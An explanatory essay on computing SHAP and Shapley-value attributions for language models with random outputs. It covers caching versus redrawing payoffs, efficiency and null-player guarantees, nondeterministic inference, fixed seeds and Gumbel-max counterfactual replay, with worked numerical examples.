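# SHAP attributions for language models whose outputs vary across samples

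## What does SHAP compute, and why would varying text be a problem for it?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It takes one prediction, such as a bank model's score for a loan applicant, and divides that number among the inputs, such as income, existing debts and age. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), building on a rule for sharing gains that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

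Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, return text instead of a score, and the text usually differs each time they are given the same prompt. Sceptics conclude that SHAP has no stable output to divide among the inputs. Whether they are right depends on what SHAP needs from a model and which part of a language model's behaviour varies.

### Sharing a payoff among players

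The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members earn something together. The members are called players, and any subset of them is a coalition. A function v gives each coalition S a single number v(S), its payoff. If the players join one at a time in a random order, each is credited with the change in payoff when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

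For player i, out of a set N of n players, the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is what player i adds to coalition S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The players before i can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways.

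When researchers apply the rule to a language model, the players are parts of the prompt. They may be tokens (the words and word fragments that the model works with), whole words, sentences, or the fields of a form. A coalition is the prompt with some parts kept and the rest removed, and the payoff is a number that describes the model's behaviour on what remains. The baseline is whatever replaces the removed parts, which may be nothing, a placeholder, or other text.

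Four properties make the Shapley value an attractive way to assign credit. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the payoff of the full prompt minus the payoff of the empty one. Symmetry means that two players that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same credit. The null-player property means that a player that never changes the payoff receives zero credit. Additivity means that when two payoffs for the same players are added together, such as a politeness score and an accuracy score, each player's credit for the total is the sum of its credits for each score.

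No other rule has all four properties. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists only Shapley's original three axioms, because his version of efficiency already covers null players. Under that version, if only the members of a coalition T affect the payoff, their credits must add up to v(T). Adding an irrelevant player to T leaves this total unchanged, so that player's credit must be zero.

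In Shapley's games the empty coalition has a value of zero, but a language model responds even to an empty prompt. In *llmSHAP*, a study of Shapley values for language models, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) therefore measure credit relative to the value of the model's response to the empty prompt, and efficiency then holds relative to that baseline.

### A prompt with two parts

Suppose a shop's chatbot receives a prompt with two parts. Part A lists what the customer needs, and part B quotes a review of a product. The shop's standing instructions are always present and receive no credit. The payoff is the probability that the response recommends the product: 0.1 with neither part, 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, and 0.8 with both. The two parts can be added in only two orders, so the whole calculation fits in a small table.

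| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The credits are 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. They sum to 0.7, which is the distance from 0.1 to 0.8.

A simpler method would remove each part from the full prompt and record the drop. That gives 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, a total of 0.9, although the two parts together add only 0.7. Alone, A adds 0.4 and B adds 0.1, so the remaining 0.2 exists only when both are present. Removing either part loses that 0.2, so the simpler method counts it twice, while the Shapley value gives half of it to each part.

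### What SHAP added to Shapley's rule

Researchers had used Shapley values to explain predictions before 2017, and Lundberg and Lee discuss three such methods. Their own contribution was to show that the rule follows from requirements on explanations in general. They considered every method whose explanation has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where M is the number of features and each z′ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. In words, the explanation is a starting value plus a fixed contribution from each feature that is present. Six existing methods had this form. One was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of a complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input.

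Lundberg and Lee then set three conditions. Local accuracy requires the starting value and the contributions to add up to the actual prediction. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the input to receive no credit. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit does not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three conditions once the treatment of absent features is settled. Any other way of assigning the contributions violates local accuracy or consistency.

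Lundberg and Lee also had to define the payoff of a coalition when some features are missing. Most models cannot run with an input missing; a credit model, for example, has no setting for "income unknown". They therefore used an average, defining the payoff of a coalition S as the expected prediction given only the features in S, written E[f(z) | z_S]. The payoff of the empty coalition is the average prediction over all inputs, which they call the base value. SHAP values divide the difference between the base value and the prediction being explained among the features.

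So SHAP averaged from the start over the values that absent features might have had. It does not average over different answers to the same input, because in this setting the same applicant gets the same score on every run.

The average is also hard to compute, and Lundberg and Lee simplify it by treating the features as independent. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the simplified payoff matches the original only if the features are independent. Otherwise, the two give different Shapley values for the same prediction. A stable output therefore doesn't guarantee a single explanation, and whole methods disagree even more. The survey cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

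SHAP requires little of a model. It needs a fixed list of features because its result is a vector with one entry for each feature the model uses, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains. It also needs one number per prediction, so if a model sorts its inputs into many classes, the user picks one class and explains the score for that class.

### Where the variation in text comes from

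A language model produces its response one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a toy customer-service model. Its input so far is "refund order please", and it has only four tokens to choose from: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. (A real model has tens or hundreds of thousands.) The network turns the input into a list of numbers, compares that list with a learned list for each candidate token, and arrives at a score for each. In the toy case the scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

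$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens.

| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
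| Ask | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Nothing is random up to this point. The network multiplies and adds with fixed weights, so the same input gives the same probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal caution, however, that on a commercial service the probabilities can shift slightly depending on how the server batches requests and which numerical routines it uses. These shifts come from engineering and are separate from the deliberate randomness that follows.

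Deliberate randomness enters during decoding, the step that chooses a token from the probabilities. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token. A sampling decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose range contains it. At temperature 1, a number below 0.637 selects "look up", one from 0.637 to 0.839 selects "escalate", and so on. Given the probabilities in the table, two separate draws would disagree on this token about 24% of the time at temperature 0.5, 53% at temperature 1 and 68% at temperature 2.

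The decoder then appends the chosen token to the input, and the model computes probabilities for the next one. An early difference therefore changes all the model's later calculations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible forms.

Yet the probability of a complete response is also fixed. It is found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The probability that a response recommends the product, 0.8 in the two-part example, is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that recommend it. This sum depends only on the prompt, the model and the decoding settings, such as temperature, even though nobody could list all the responses to compute it. A user sees only one response, which either recommends the product or doesn't.

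### Four objections in one

Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, that current explanation methods cannot meet regulators' requirements for financial systems built on language models. They object that the computation SHAP requires grows exponentially with the number of tokens, but the instability they report is in LIME. Molnar, in *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, defends SHAP by arguing that a language model is a classifier over possible next tokens, and that its probabilities are ordinary numbers that Shapley values can explain.

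The claim that varying text defeats SHAP combines four objections: text is not a number, the number assigned to it changes on each draw, an explanation of one response may not apply to the next, and prompts are not fixed lists of features. These difficulties are not specific to Shapley values, since Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) met similar ones in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* with a different technique, which looks for changes to a prompt that would change the outcome.

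The simplest problem is that SHAP needs a number and the model produces text, which would be a problem even if the model returned the same words every time. The Shapley formula subtracts one payoff from another, and paragraphs can't be subtracted. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024), which extends LIME and SHAP to models that generate text, lists text output as the first challenge, ahead of the cost of running the model and the length of its inputs. The solution is to give each response a numerical score. Goethals and colleagues use a second model to rate each response for political leaning, toxicity or sentiment, and treat the two models together as one system with a numerical output. In the two-part example, the score is whether the response recommends the product. The credits then explain only the chosen score. Part B might have little effect on whether the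 chatbot recommends the product but a large effect on how warmly it does so.

Whether the number changes on each draw, as the objection claims, depends on how it is obtained. Suppose an analyst doesn't have the probabilities in the example, and instead generates one response independently for each of the four coalitions, scoring it 1 if it recommends the product and 0 if not. In 28.8% of such experiments, only the responses to A alone and to the full prompt recommend the product, and the formula gives all the credit to A. In another 28.8%, only the response to the full prompt recommends it, and A and B get 0.5 each. In 7.2%, only the response to A alone recommends it, and B gets −0.5, as if the review had made a recommendation less likely. The prompt and the model are the same in all three cases.

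Naudot and colleagues note that the Shapley value's guarantees depend on the model being deterministic. Goethals and colleagues observe that a change in output that seems to come from editing the prompt may also appear when the unedited prompt is run again. This objection does not apply when the payoff is computed directly from the model's probabilities, because those do not depend on which output is sampled.

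An explanation of one response may not apply to the next, because a language model has a distribution of responses to each prompt. *Beyond One Output* (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers to learn when this variation matters to the people who use such models. Suppose one response in the example recommends the product for its price. An analyst could measure how each part of the prompt affects the probability of that exact wording and get a perfectly repeatable answer. But the next response might recommend the product for its battery life, and one in five would not recommend it at all. The credits for the first wording may not apply to these other responses. The credits of 0.5 and 0.2 avoid this problem because their payoff already counts every response the model could give. However, they do not explain why a customer received one particular response, which may be what the customer wants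 to know.

The last objection is that a prompt has no fixed set of features, whereas a bank's data has the same columns, such as income and age, for every applicant. The analyst has to decide whether to split the prompt into tokens, words or sentences, and the order of these pieces carries meaning that an unordered list of features leaves out. Small pieces are also a problem because a sentence with random tokens missing is often ungrammatical. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that token-level changes badly corrupt syntax in open-ended generation, and it uses whole sentences as features instead. The remark is about LIME, but SHAP removes pieces of the input in the same way. Goethals and colleagues mostly use single words as features, and whole sentences in one case study. They mostly replace removed text with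 underscores, which, unlike plain deletion, signal to the model that something was there.

These decisions change the credits even when nothing is random. Suppose part A consists of two sentences that have an effect only together. If we treat them as two players instead of one, each gets about 0.27, for a combined 0.53, and B drops from 0.2 to 0.17. The total is still 0.7, and the model, the prompt and all the probabilities are unchanged.

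## Do SHAP's guarantees survive random output?

The Shapley formula uses each coalition's payoff in several places. If the payoff comes from a sampled response, an analyst can either store the first result for each coalition and reuse it, or run the model again whenever the formula needs it. Naudot and colleagues show that this choice determines whether the credits still add up.

In their analysis, a coalition S has a distribution D(S) of possible scores instead of a single value v(S). The analyst draws n scores from it and averages them:

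$$h_n(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} d_k, \qquad d_k \sim \mathcal{D}(S)$$

Each d_k is the score of one response to the cut-down prompt, such as the 1 or 0 in the shop example. Naudot and colleagues replace v with h in the Shapley formula and check whether efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property still hold. They leave out additivity because they never add games together.

### How redraws break the sum

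For the prompt with two parts, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(A)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(AB)-v(B)]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[v(B)-v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

The payoff of A alone has a plus sign in the first line and a minus sign in the second, so it cancels when we add the two credits, as does the payoff of B alone. This leaves only v(AB) − v(∅), the total that efficiency requires. With more players, the intermediate coalitions also cancel.

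The cancellation requires v(A) to be the same number in both lines. If the analyst runs the model again for the second line, the two numbers are independent draws and may differ. Here are two possible sets of yes/no draws from the shop's chatbot:

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

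Within each set, the credits correctly total 1, because the payoff rises from 0 to 1. But if the analyst computes A's credit from the first set and B's from the second, they total 2, although the payoff can rise by at most 1.

This combination comes up in only about 2% of experiments, but smaller mismatches are common. The draws for A alone and B alone fail to cancel in 58% of experiments. Naudot and colleagues therefore conclude that efficiency is not guaranteed under independent redraws, though the sum can still come out right by luck.

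### Four variants

Naudot and colleagues compare four ways of computing credits. The plain variant reruns the model each time it uses a coalition, while the cached variant stores one payoff per coalition and reuses it. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values within small groups of neighbouring parts, keeping the rest of the prompt in place, then averages each part's credits over the groups that contain it. Leave-one-out, the simpler method from the shop example, removes one part at a time from the full prompt.

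| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the plain variant fails because of randomness. Leave-one-out gave a total of 0.9 instead of 0.7 in the shop example, even though the payoffs were exact. The sliding window also fails on a deterministic model, which Naudot and colleagues prove with a game of four players, a to d. In this game, a and b together earn 1, b and c together earn 1, all four earn 2, and every other coalition earns nothing.

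With windows of two players, their algorithm gives credits of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. These total 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c receive different credits although they are interchangeable in the game. (The published calculation leaves out the players outside each window and arrives at a total of 1.25, but the conclusion is the same.)

Leave-one-out has another weakness, not shown in the table: it gives a null player zero, but it can also give zero to a part that matters. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that retrieves notes from earlier conversations before answering a question. In some cases they planted two false notes, each enough on its own to make the answer wrong. The answer stays wrong when either note is removed, so leave-one-out gives both zero credit, while the Shapley value divides the harm equally between them.

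In these cases, leave-one-out ranked only 11% to 16% of the planted notes among the two most harmful, depending on the type of error. Estimated Shapley values ranked 82% to 85% of them in the top two. Yang and colleagues chose pairs where removing either note alone would not fix the answer, so the figures do not measure how often such pairs occur in practice.

### What caching fixes

The cached variant is the only one of the four with all three properties. Once the analyst has stored a number for every coalition, those numbers form a deterministic game, so Shapley's proofs apply. With ten parts, caching also reduces the number of model calls from the plain variant's 10,240 to 1,024.

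But the stored numbers may be unrepresentative. If the analyst stores the first set of draws in the table, A receives all the credit and B none, though the total is exactly right. Recomputing from the same store gives the same answer every time. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random to users than it is.

Caching doesn't make any individual credit more accurate either. The formula for one player uses each coalition exactly once, so cached values are reused only when we compute the next player's credit. With one draw per coalition, A's credit varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.41, with or without caching. Caching only makes the errors consistent across players, so that the credits sum to the difference between the cached values of the full and empty coalitions.

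The credits' total is also exact only for the stored draws. In the shop example, the credits are supposed to divide a true difference of 0.7, but their total comes out as 1 in 72% of experiments, 0 in 26% and −1 in 2%.

### The expected payoff is not random

There is a simple reply to the claim that random output invalidates the Shapley value. Although individual responses vary, their average over all possible responses does not. We can therefore define the payoff of a coalition as

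$$\bar v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid S)}[r(y)]$$

where y is a response to the prompt containing only S, p is the model's distribution over such responses, and r(y) is the score. Yang and colleagues define their payoff this way, with the retrieved notes as players and the correctness of the answer as the score.

For a given model, prompt, scoring rule and decoding settings, each coalition has one expected payoff. Shapley's theorem requires only one number per coalition, so all four properties, including additivity, hold exactly. The probabilities in the shop example are expected payoffs, so the exact credits of 0.5 and 0.2 stay the same however much individual responses vary.

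The credits from sampled responses are also correct on average. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2021) treat a game with random payoffs as a collection of ordinary games, one for each possible outcome of the randomness, and show that the average of these games' Shapley values equals the Shapley values of the average game.

In the shop example, the four yes/no draws have sixteen possible outcomes, and each outcome defines a deterministic game with its own credits. An analyst who caches one draw per coalition picks one of these games at random. The average of the sixteen games' credits, weighted by each game's probability, exactly equals the true credits.

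Covert and Lee's result follows from additivity. Naudot and colleagues set that property aside, saying they never combine games, but an average of draws is a combination of games. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), a study of how to value datasets, likewise treats each realization as a deterministic game, with randomness only between realizations.

Shapley's rule extends to random payoffs. In *Explaining the Uncertain*, Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) replace each payoff with a random variable and prove that only one way of assigning credits satisfies the corresponding versions of symmetry, efficiency and linearity. These credits are also random, and their averages are the Shapley values of the expected payoff.

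In this version, v(S) must be the same random quantity everywhere it appears in the formula. The cached variant meets this condition, unlike the plain variant. Chau and colleagues also assume a constant payoff for the empty coalition, but a language model's response to an empty prompt can vary. The terms still cancel in that case, and the credits add up to the difference between the payoffs drawn for the full and empty prompts.

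### Does repeated sampling restore efficiency?

In practice, nobody can average over every possible response, so the analyst has to estimate the expected payoff from a limited number of draws. Naudot and colleagues recommend repeated sampling to make credits more stable, but say that it "does not restore efficiency under stochastic redraws". This is true if the analyst computes a new average each time the formula uses a coalition, but not if the analyst computes one average per coalition and reuses it.

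Suppose an analyst runs the shop's chatbot 100 times on each of the four coalitions and finds recommendation rates of 0.12 with neither A nor B, 0.47 with A alone, 0.22 with B alone and 0.79 with both. The credits are 0.46 for A and 0.21 for B, which add up to 0.67, exactly the measured difference of 0.79 − 0.12. A second batch of 400 responses gives rates of 0.08, 0.53, 0.19 and 0.82, in the same order. The credits are now 0.54 and 0.20, which add up to 0.74, again exactly the measured difference.

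If the analyst instead takes A's credit from the first batch and B's from the second, the total is 0.66, which matches neither difference. More sampling shrinks such mismatches but does not remove them. The part of the error that comes from redrawing A alone and B alone has a standard deviation of about 0.45 with one draw per use and about 0.045 with 100 draws per use.

Yang and colleagues prove the general case. For any order in which the players join, each player's contribution is the difference between the stored payoffs before and after that player arrives. When the contributions are added, the intermediate payoffs cancel, leaving the last payoff minus the first. This holds for every order, so it also holds for the average over orders. The proof applies whether the stored payoffs are single draws, averages of 100 draws or exact expectations.

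The method that Naudot and colleagues describe lets an analyst combine caching with repeated sampling, although their closing discussion presents the two as alternatives. Their caching procedure stores whatever h returns, and they define h as an average of n draws. With n = 100, the procedure stores one average of 100 draws for each coalition, and their proof of efficiency applies.

Using both gives exact sums and less noise, but the credits are still estimates. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the stored payoffs and do not limit how far the computed credits can be from the true expected-payoff credits unless we also know how accurate the stored payoffs are. For example, if every stored payoff is within 0.05 of its true value, each difference between two payoffs is off by at most 0.1. A credit is a weighted average of such differences, so it is also off by at most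 0.1.

A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual credits are right. Covert and Lee explain that KernelSHAP, a widely used method for estimating SHAP values, imposes the correct total as a constraint. Its credits would add up even if every intermediate payoff were badly wrong.

### Parts that have no effect

According to the table, the plain variant keeps the null-player property even with random output, but this does not guarantee that an irrelevant part of the prompt will receive zero credit. Naudot and colleagues prove only that a part receives zero if the measured payoff is the same with and without it in every comparison. They call this an "if observed, then guaranteed" property and say they do not claim the condition is likely to hold.

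When output is random, SHAP often gives nonzero credit to a part of the prompt that has no effect. Suppose we add a third part, C, to the shop's prompt. C is a line with today's date, and it never changes the probability of a recommendation. To compute C's credit, the analyst compares one response generated with the date to an independent response generated without it, in each of four cases: with neither A nor B, with only A, with only B, and with both.

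Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, give the probability that two such yes/no draws agree. If the chance of a "yes" is π in both cases, it is

$$\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2$$

Two independent samples agree with probability 0.82 when π is 0.1, but only 0.5 when π is 0.5. The date counts as a null player in the measurements only if all four comparisons agree, which happens in 19% of experiments. In another 7%, the differences cancel. In the remaining 74%, the date receives positive or negative credit although it has no effect. The standard deviation of this spurious credit is 0.28, larger than B's true credit of 0.2.

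More sampling brings the date's credit closer to zero but makes exact agreement less likely. When the chance of a recommendation is 0.5, two single draws agree half the time, but two averages of 100 draws are exactly equal only about 6% of the time. Two different responses will almost never get exactly the same score on a continuous scale.

Symmetry has the same limitation. Two parts with identical true effects will usually have slightly different measured effects, so symmetry no longer requires their credits to be equal. Caching does not help, because the responses with and without the date are still drawn separately. The cached game satisfies the null-player property, but the date is usually not a null player in it. The guarantee is useful for the expected payoff, where the date's credit is exactly zero. Estimates should therefore include a margin of error, so readers can tell whether a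 small credit is distinguishable from zero.

### What the experiment measured

Naudot and colleagues also tested their variants on gpt-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, using a public dataset that matches lists of symptoms to diseases. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely condition. Each symptom was a player, and the payoff for a coalition of symptoms was the similarity between the response to that coalition and a response to the full list, measured using a second model that turns text into vectors.

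They treated the plain variant as the "gold standard" and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the credits from the other three variants matched it. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other. They ran the comparison at temperature 0.2 without a fixed seed (the number that initialises the random draws), and again at temperature 0 with one.

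The cached variant's agreement with the plain one varied least as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out's agreement varied most, and that of a sliding window of three symptoms was in between. The running times of the plain and cached variants grew exponentially between four and ten symptoms, while those of the other two grew roughly in proportion to the number of symptoms.

The plain variant serves as the gold standard, but it is itself noisy. For any one symptom, the plain and cached variants apply the same formula to the same number of independently sampled responses, so the plain variant's credit is no more accurate than the cached variant's. Any disagreement between them is due to sampling noise. When leave-one-out and the sliding window disagree with the plain variant, the disagreement combines this noise with the error from using fewer coalitions. Running the plain variant twice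 would have shown how much its credits vary between runs. A better standard would be credits computed from stored averages of many responses per coalition.

Cosine similarity is also a poor test of efficiency because it ignores the overall scale of the credits. Doubling every exact Shapley value would make the total wrong but leave the similarity at 1. In the shop example, leave-one-out's credits have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the exact Shapley values, even though their total is too high by 0.2. The experiment therefore could not show how badly the plain variant violates efficiency, the main failure the theory predicted.

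The experiment's temperature of 0.2 also limits the results, because it is a mild test of how randomness affects the credits. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-service model, two draws of the next token disagree less than 1% of the time at 0.2, compared with 53% at temperature 1, though differences can still build up over a long response. Naudot and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration of their theory and did not study how the results change at higher temperatures.

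## Does fixing the random seed solve the problem?

An analyst can make SHAP credits more repeatable by having the decoder always take the most probable token, fixing the seed that starts the random draws, or reusing the same random numbers for every coalition. All three methods also change what the credits measure.

### Always taking the likeliest token

At temperature 0 the decoder is greedy, so the credits describe how each part of the prompt changes the model's top-ranked tokens. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers with a single token, "yes" for a recommendation or "no" for none. It answers "no" with neither part of the prompt and "yes" with both. The review (B) alone raises the probability of "yes" from 0.1 to 0.2, but this increase doesn't show in the greedy output because "no" is still more probable.

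With the customer's needs (A) alone, "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5. If the decoder picks "yes", A receives a credit of 1 and B receives 0. If it picks "no", each receives 0.5. Neither result matches the exact credits of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

Greedy decoding may also produce text unlike what customers see. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that language models perform worse when forced to choose tokens deterministically. If the shop runs its chatbot at temperature 1, credits computed at temperature 0 explain a version of the chatbot that no customer uses.

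### Why temperature 0 still varies on a server

Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same text each time either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding wipes out the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

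According to the post, the same prompt can produce slightly different token scores from one request to the next because servers process requests from several users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums. A user can't control how busy the server is, and so can't control the batch size. For ordinary text generation, the post rejects the common explanation that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the server computes exactly the same numbers when given exactly the same set of requests.

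Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same in every response. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". By 1,000 tokens, the responses had split into 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times.

A rounding difference can change SHAP values when two tokens are almost tied for some coalition. In the shop example, it could change the response to A alone and move B's credit from 0 to 0.5. With ten parts, such a near-tie could occur in any of the 1,024 coalitions.

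The lab then replaced the server's routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, generation with the new routines took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer.

Later that month, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, used these routines to add a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this mode was about 34% slower on average with two of the three sets of attention routines it tested. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced one. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed for each request, so it can repeat a response at temperatures above 0. At its release, it did not support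 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

### Fixing the seed

The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is completely determined by the seed. If an analyst sets the seed once, before evaluating the first coalition, each coalition gets different random numbers. Rerunning the whole experiment then gives the same credits, as long as the server is also deterministic.

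SHAP credits computed with a fixed seed explain one set of draws. In the shop example, fixing the seed selects one of the sixteen possible yes/no games, just as caching one draw per coalition does. A single seed doesn't show how much the credits would differ under another, so the analyst has to try several to find out.

Alternatively, the analyst can reset the seed before each coalition, so that every coalition gets the same random numbers. The credits then measure something more interesting: how the response would have changed if the prompt had been different but the random numbers had been the same. If the sampler returns "yes" whenever its random number is below the probability of a recommendation, a single random number now determines all four responses.

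| Random number | Coalitions that get "yes" | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | All four | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | A alone, B alone, both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | A alone, both | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.8 | None | 0 | 0 |

No single number gives the exact credits, but averaging the credits over all the numbers does. In the last row, the parts of the prompt receive no credit, even though together they raise the probability of a recommendation from 0.1 to 0.8.

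### Replaying the noise

With more than two tokens, we need a rule for what "the same luck" means. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that gives each candidate token its own random number. The sampler adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + U_t), \qquad U_t = -\log(-\log u_t)$$

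Here p_t is the probability of token t, and u_t is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second formula turns u_t into Gumbel noise, which ensures that each token is chosen with probability p_t. The trick therefore leaves the model's distribution of responses unchanged.

Suppose the chatbot now chooses among three tokens, "buy", "compare" and "skip", and only "buy" counts as a recommendation. The sampler draws noise of 0.40 for "buy", 0.70 for "compare" and −0.30 for "skip". The analyst reuses these values for every version of the prompt. Each cell below gives the token's probability, followed by the sum of its logarithm and the token's noise.

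| Prompt | Buy | Compare | Skip | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.80: 0.18 | 0.15: −1.20 | 0.05: −3.30 | Buy |
| A alone | 0.50: −0.29 | 0.30: −0.50 | 0.20: −1.91 | Buy |
| B alone | 0.20: −1.21 | 0.50: 0.01 | 0.30: −1.50 | Compare |
| Neither | 0.10: −1.90 | 0.30: −0.50 | 0.60: −0.81 | Compare |

With this noise, A receives all the credit. With noise of −0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 instead, only the full prompt leads to "buy", so A and B receive 0.5 each.

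For longer responses, the sampler draws new noise at each position. Chatzi and colleagues save memory by storing the random number generator's state at each step and recreating the noise from it. They warn that reusing the seed is not enough if the altered input already contains part of the response, because the generator then starts from the wrong position. The same seed can be enough if the response is generated from its first token. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, share noise between different models this way and note that the default sampler in PyTorch, a common software library, already uses Gumbel-max.

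Replaying the noise favours the original response. If the model chose "yes" over "no" with probability 0.6, and the altered prompt raises that probability to 0.7, the replay is certain to produce "yes" again, whereas a fresh draw would produce "no" 30% of the time. Chatzi and colleagues call this property counterfactual stability. Another token can replace the original only if its probability has risen by a larger factor. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes that these replays always raise the probability of the observed token.

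Replaying the noise does not always keep a long text close to the original. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magical island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve and replayed the noise. The opening stayed almost word for word the same, but Maeve used the island's wish to bring back her lost love. A name that seems irrelevant to the plot shifted the token probabilities enough to change the ending. In a larger test with about 4,000 altered responses, replayed continuations were still closer to the originals than freshly sampled ones were.

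An analyst who has only the text can sample noise that would have produced it, but can't replay the original noise exactly. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) first sample a total, meaning the model's score plus noise, for each observed token. They then sample lower totals for the other candidate tokens and subtract the model's scores to get the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the same response can have several counterfactual versions. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of generating student writing, uses recovered noise to adjust how closely new text resembles a reference.

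Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to examine edits to a model. One edit was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences that placed it in Paris and replayed the noise behind them in the edited model. Only 54.6% of the new versions mentioned Rome, and unrelated details often changed as well.

### Would the model really have answered that way?

It's tempting to treat a replayed response as the answer the customer would have received from a different prompt. Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that there is usually no such single answer. On his view, a language model is meant to be a source of truly random text, and the generator is merely a way of imitating randomness. To learn what the model might have produced from another prompt, we simply run it on that prompt. The original response tells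 us nothing more about the result:

$$P^*(y^* \mid y, x, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

The left side is the probability of response y* to an altered prompt x*, given that the model actually produced y from x. The right side is the probability of y* for x* without that condition.

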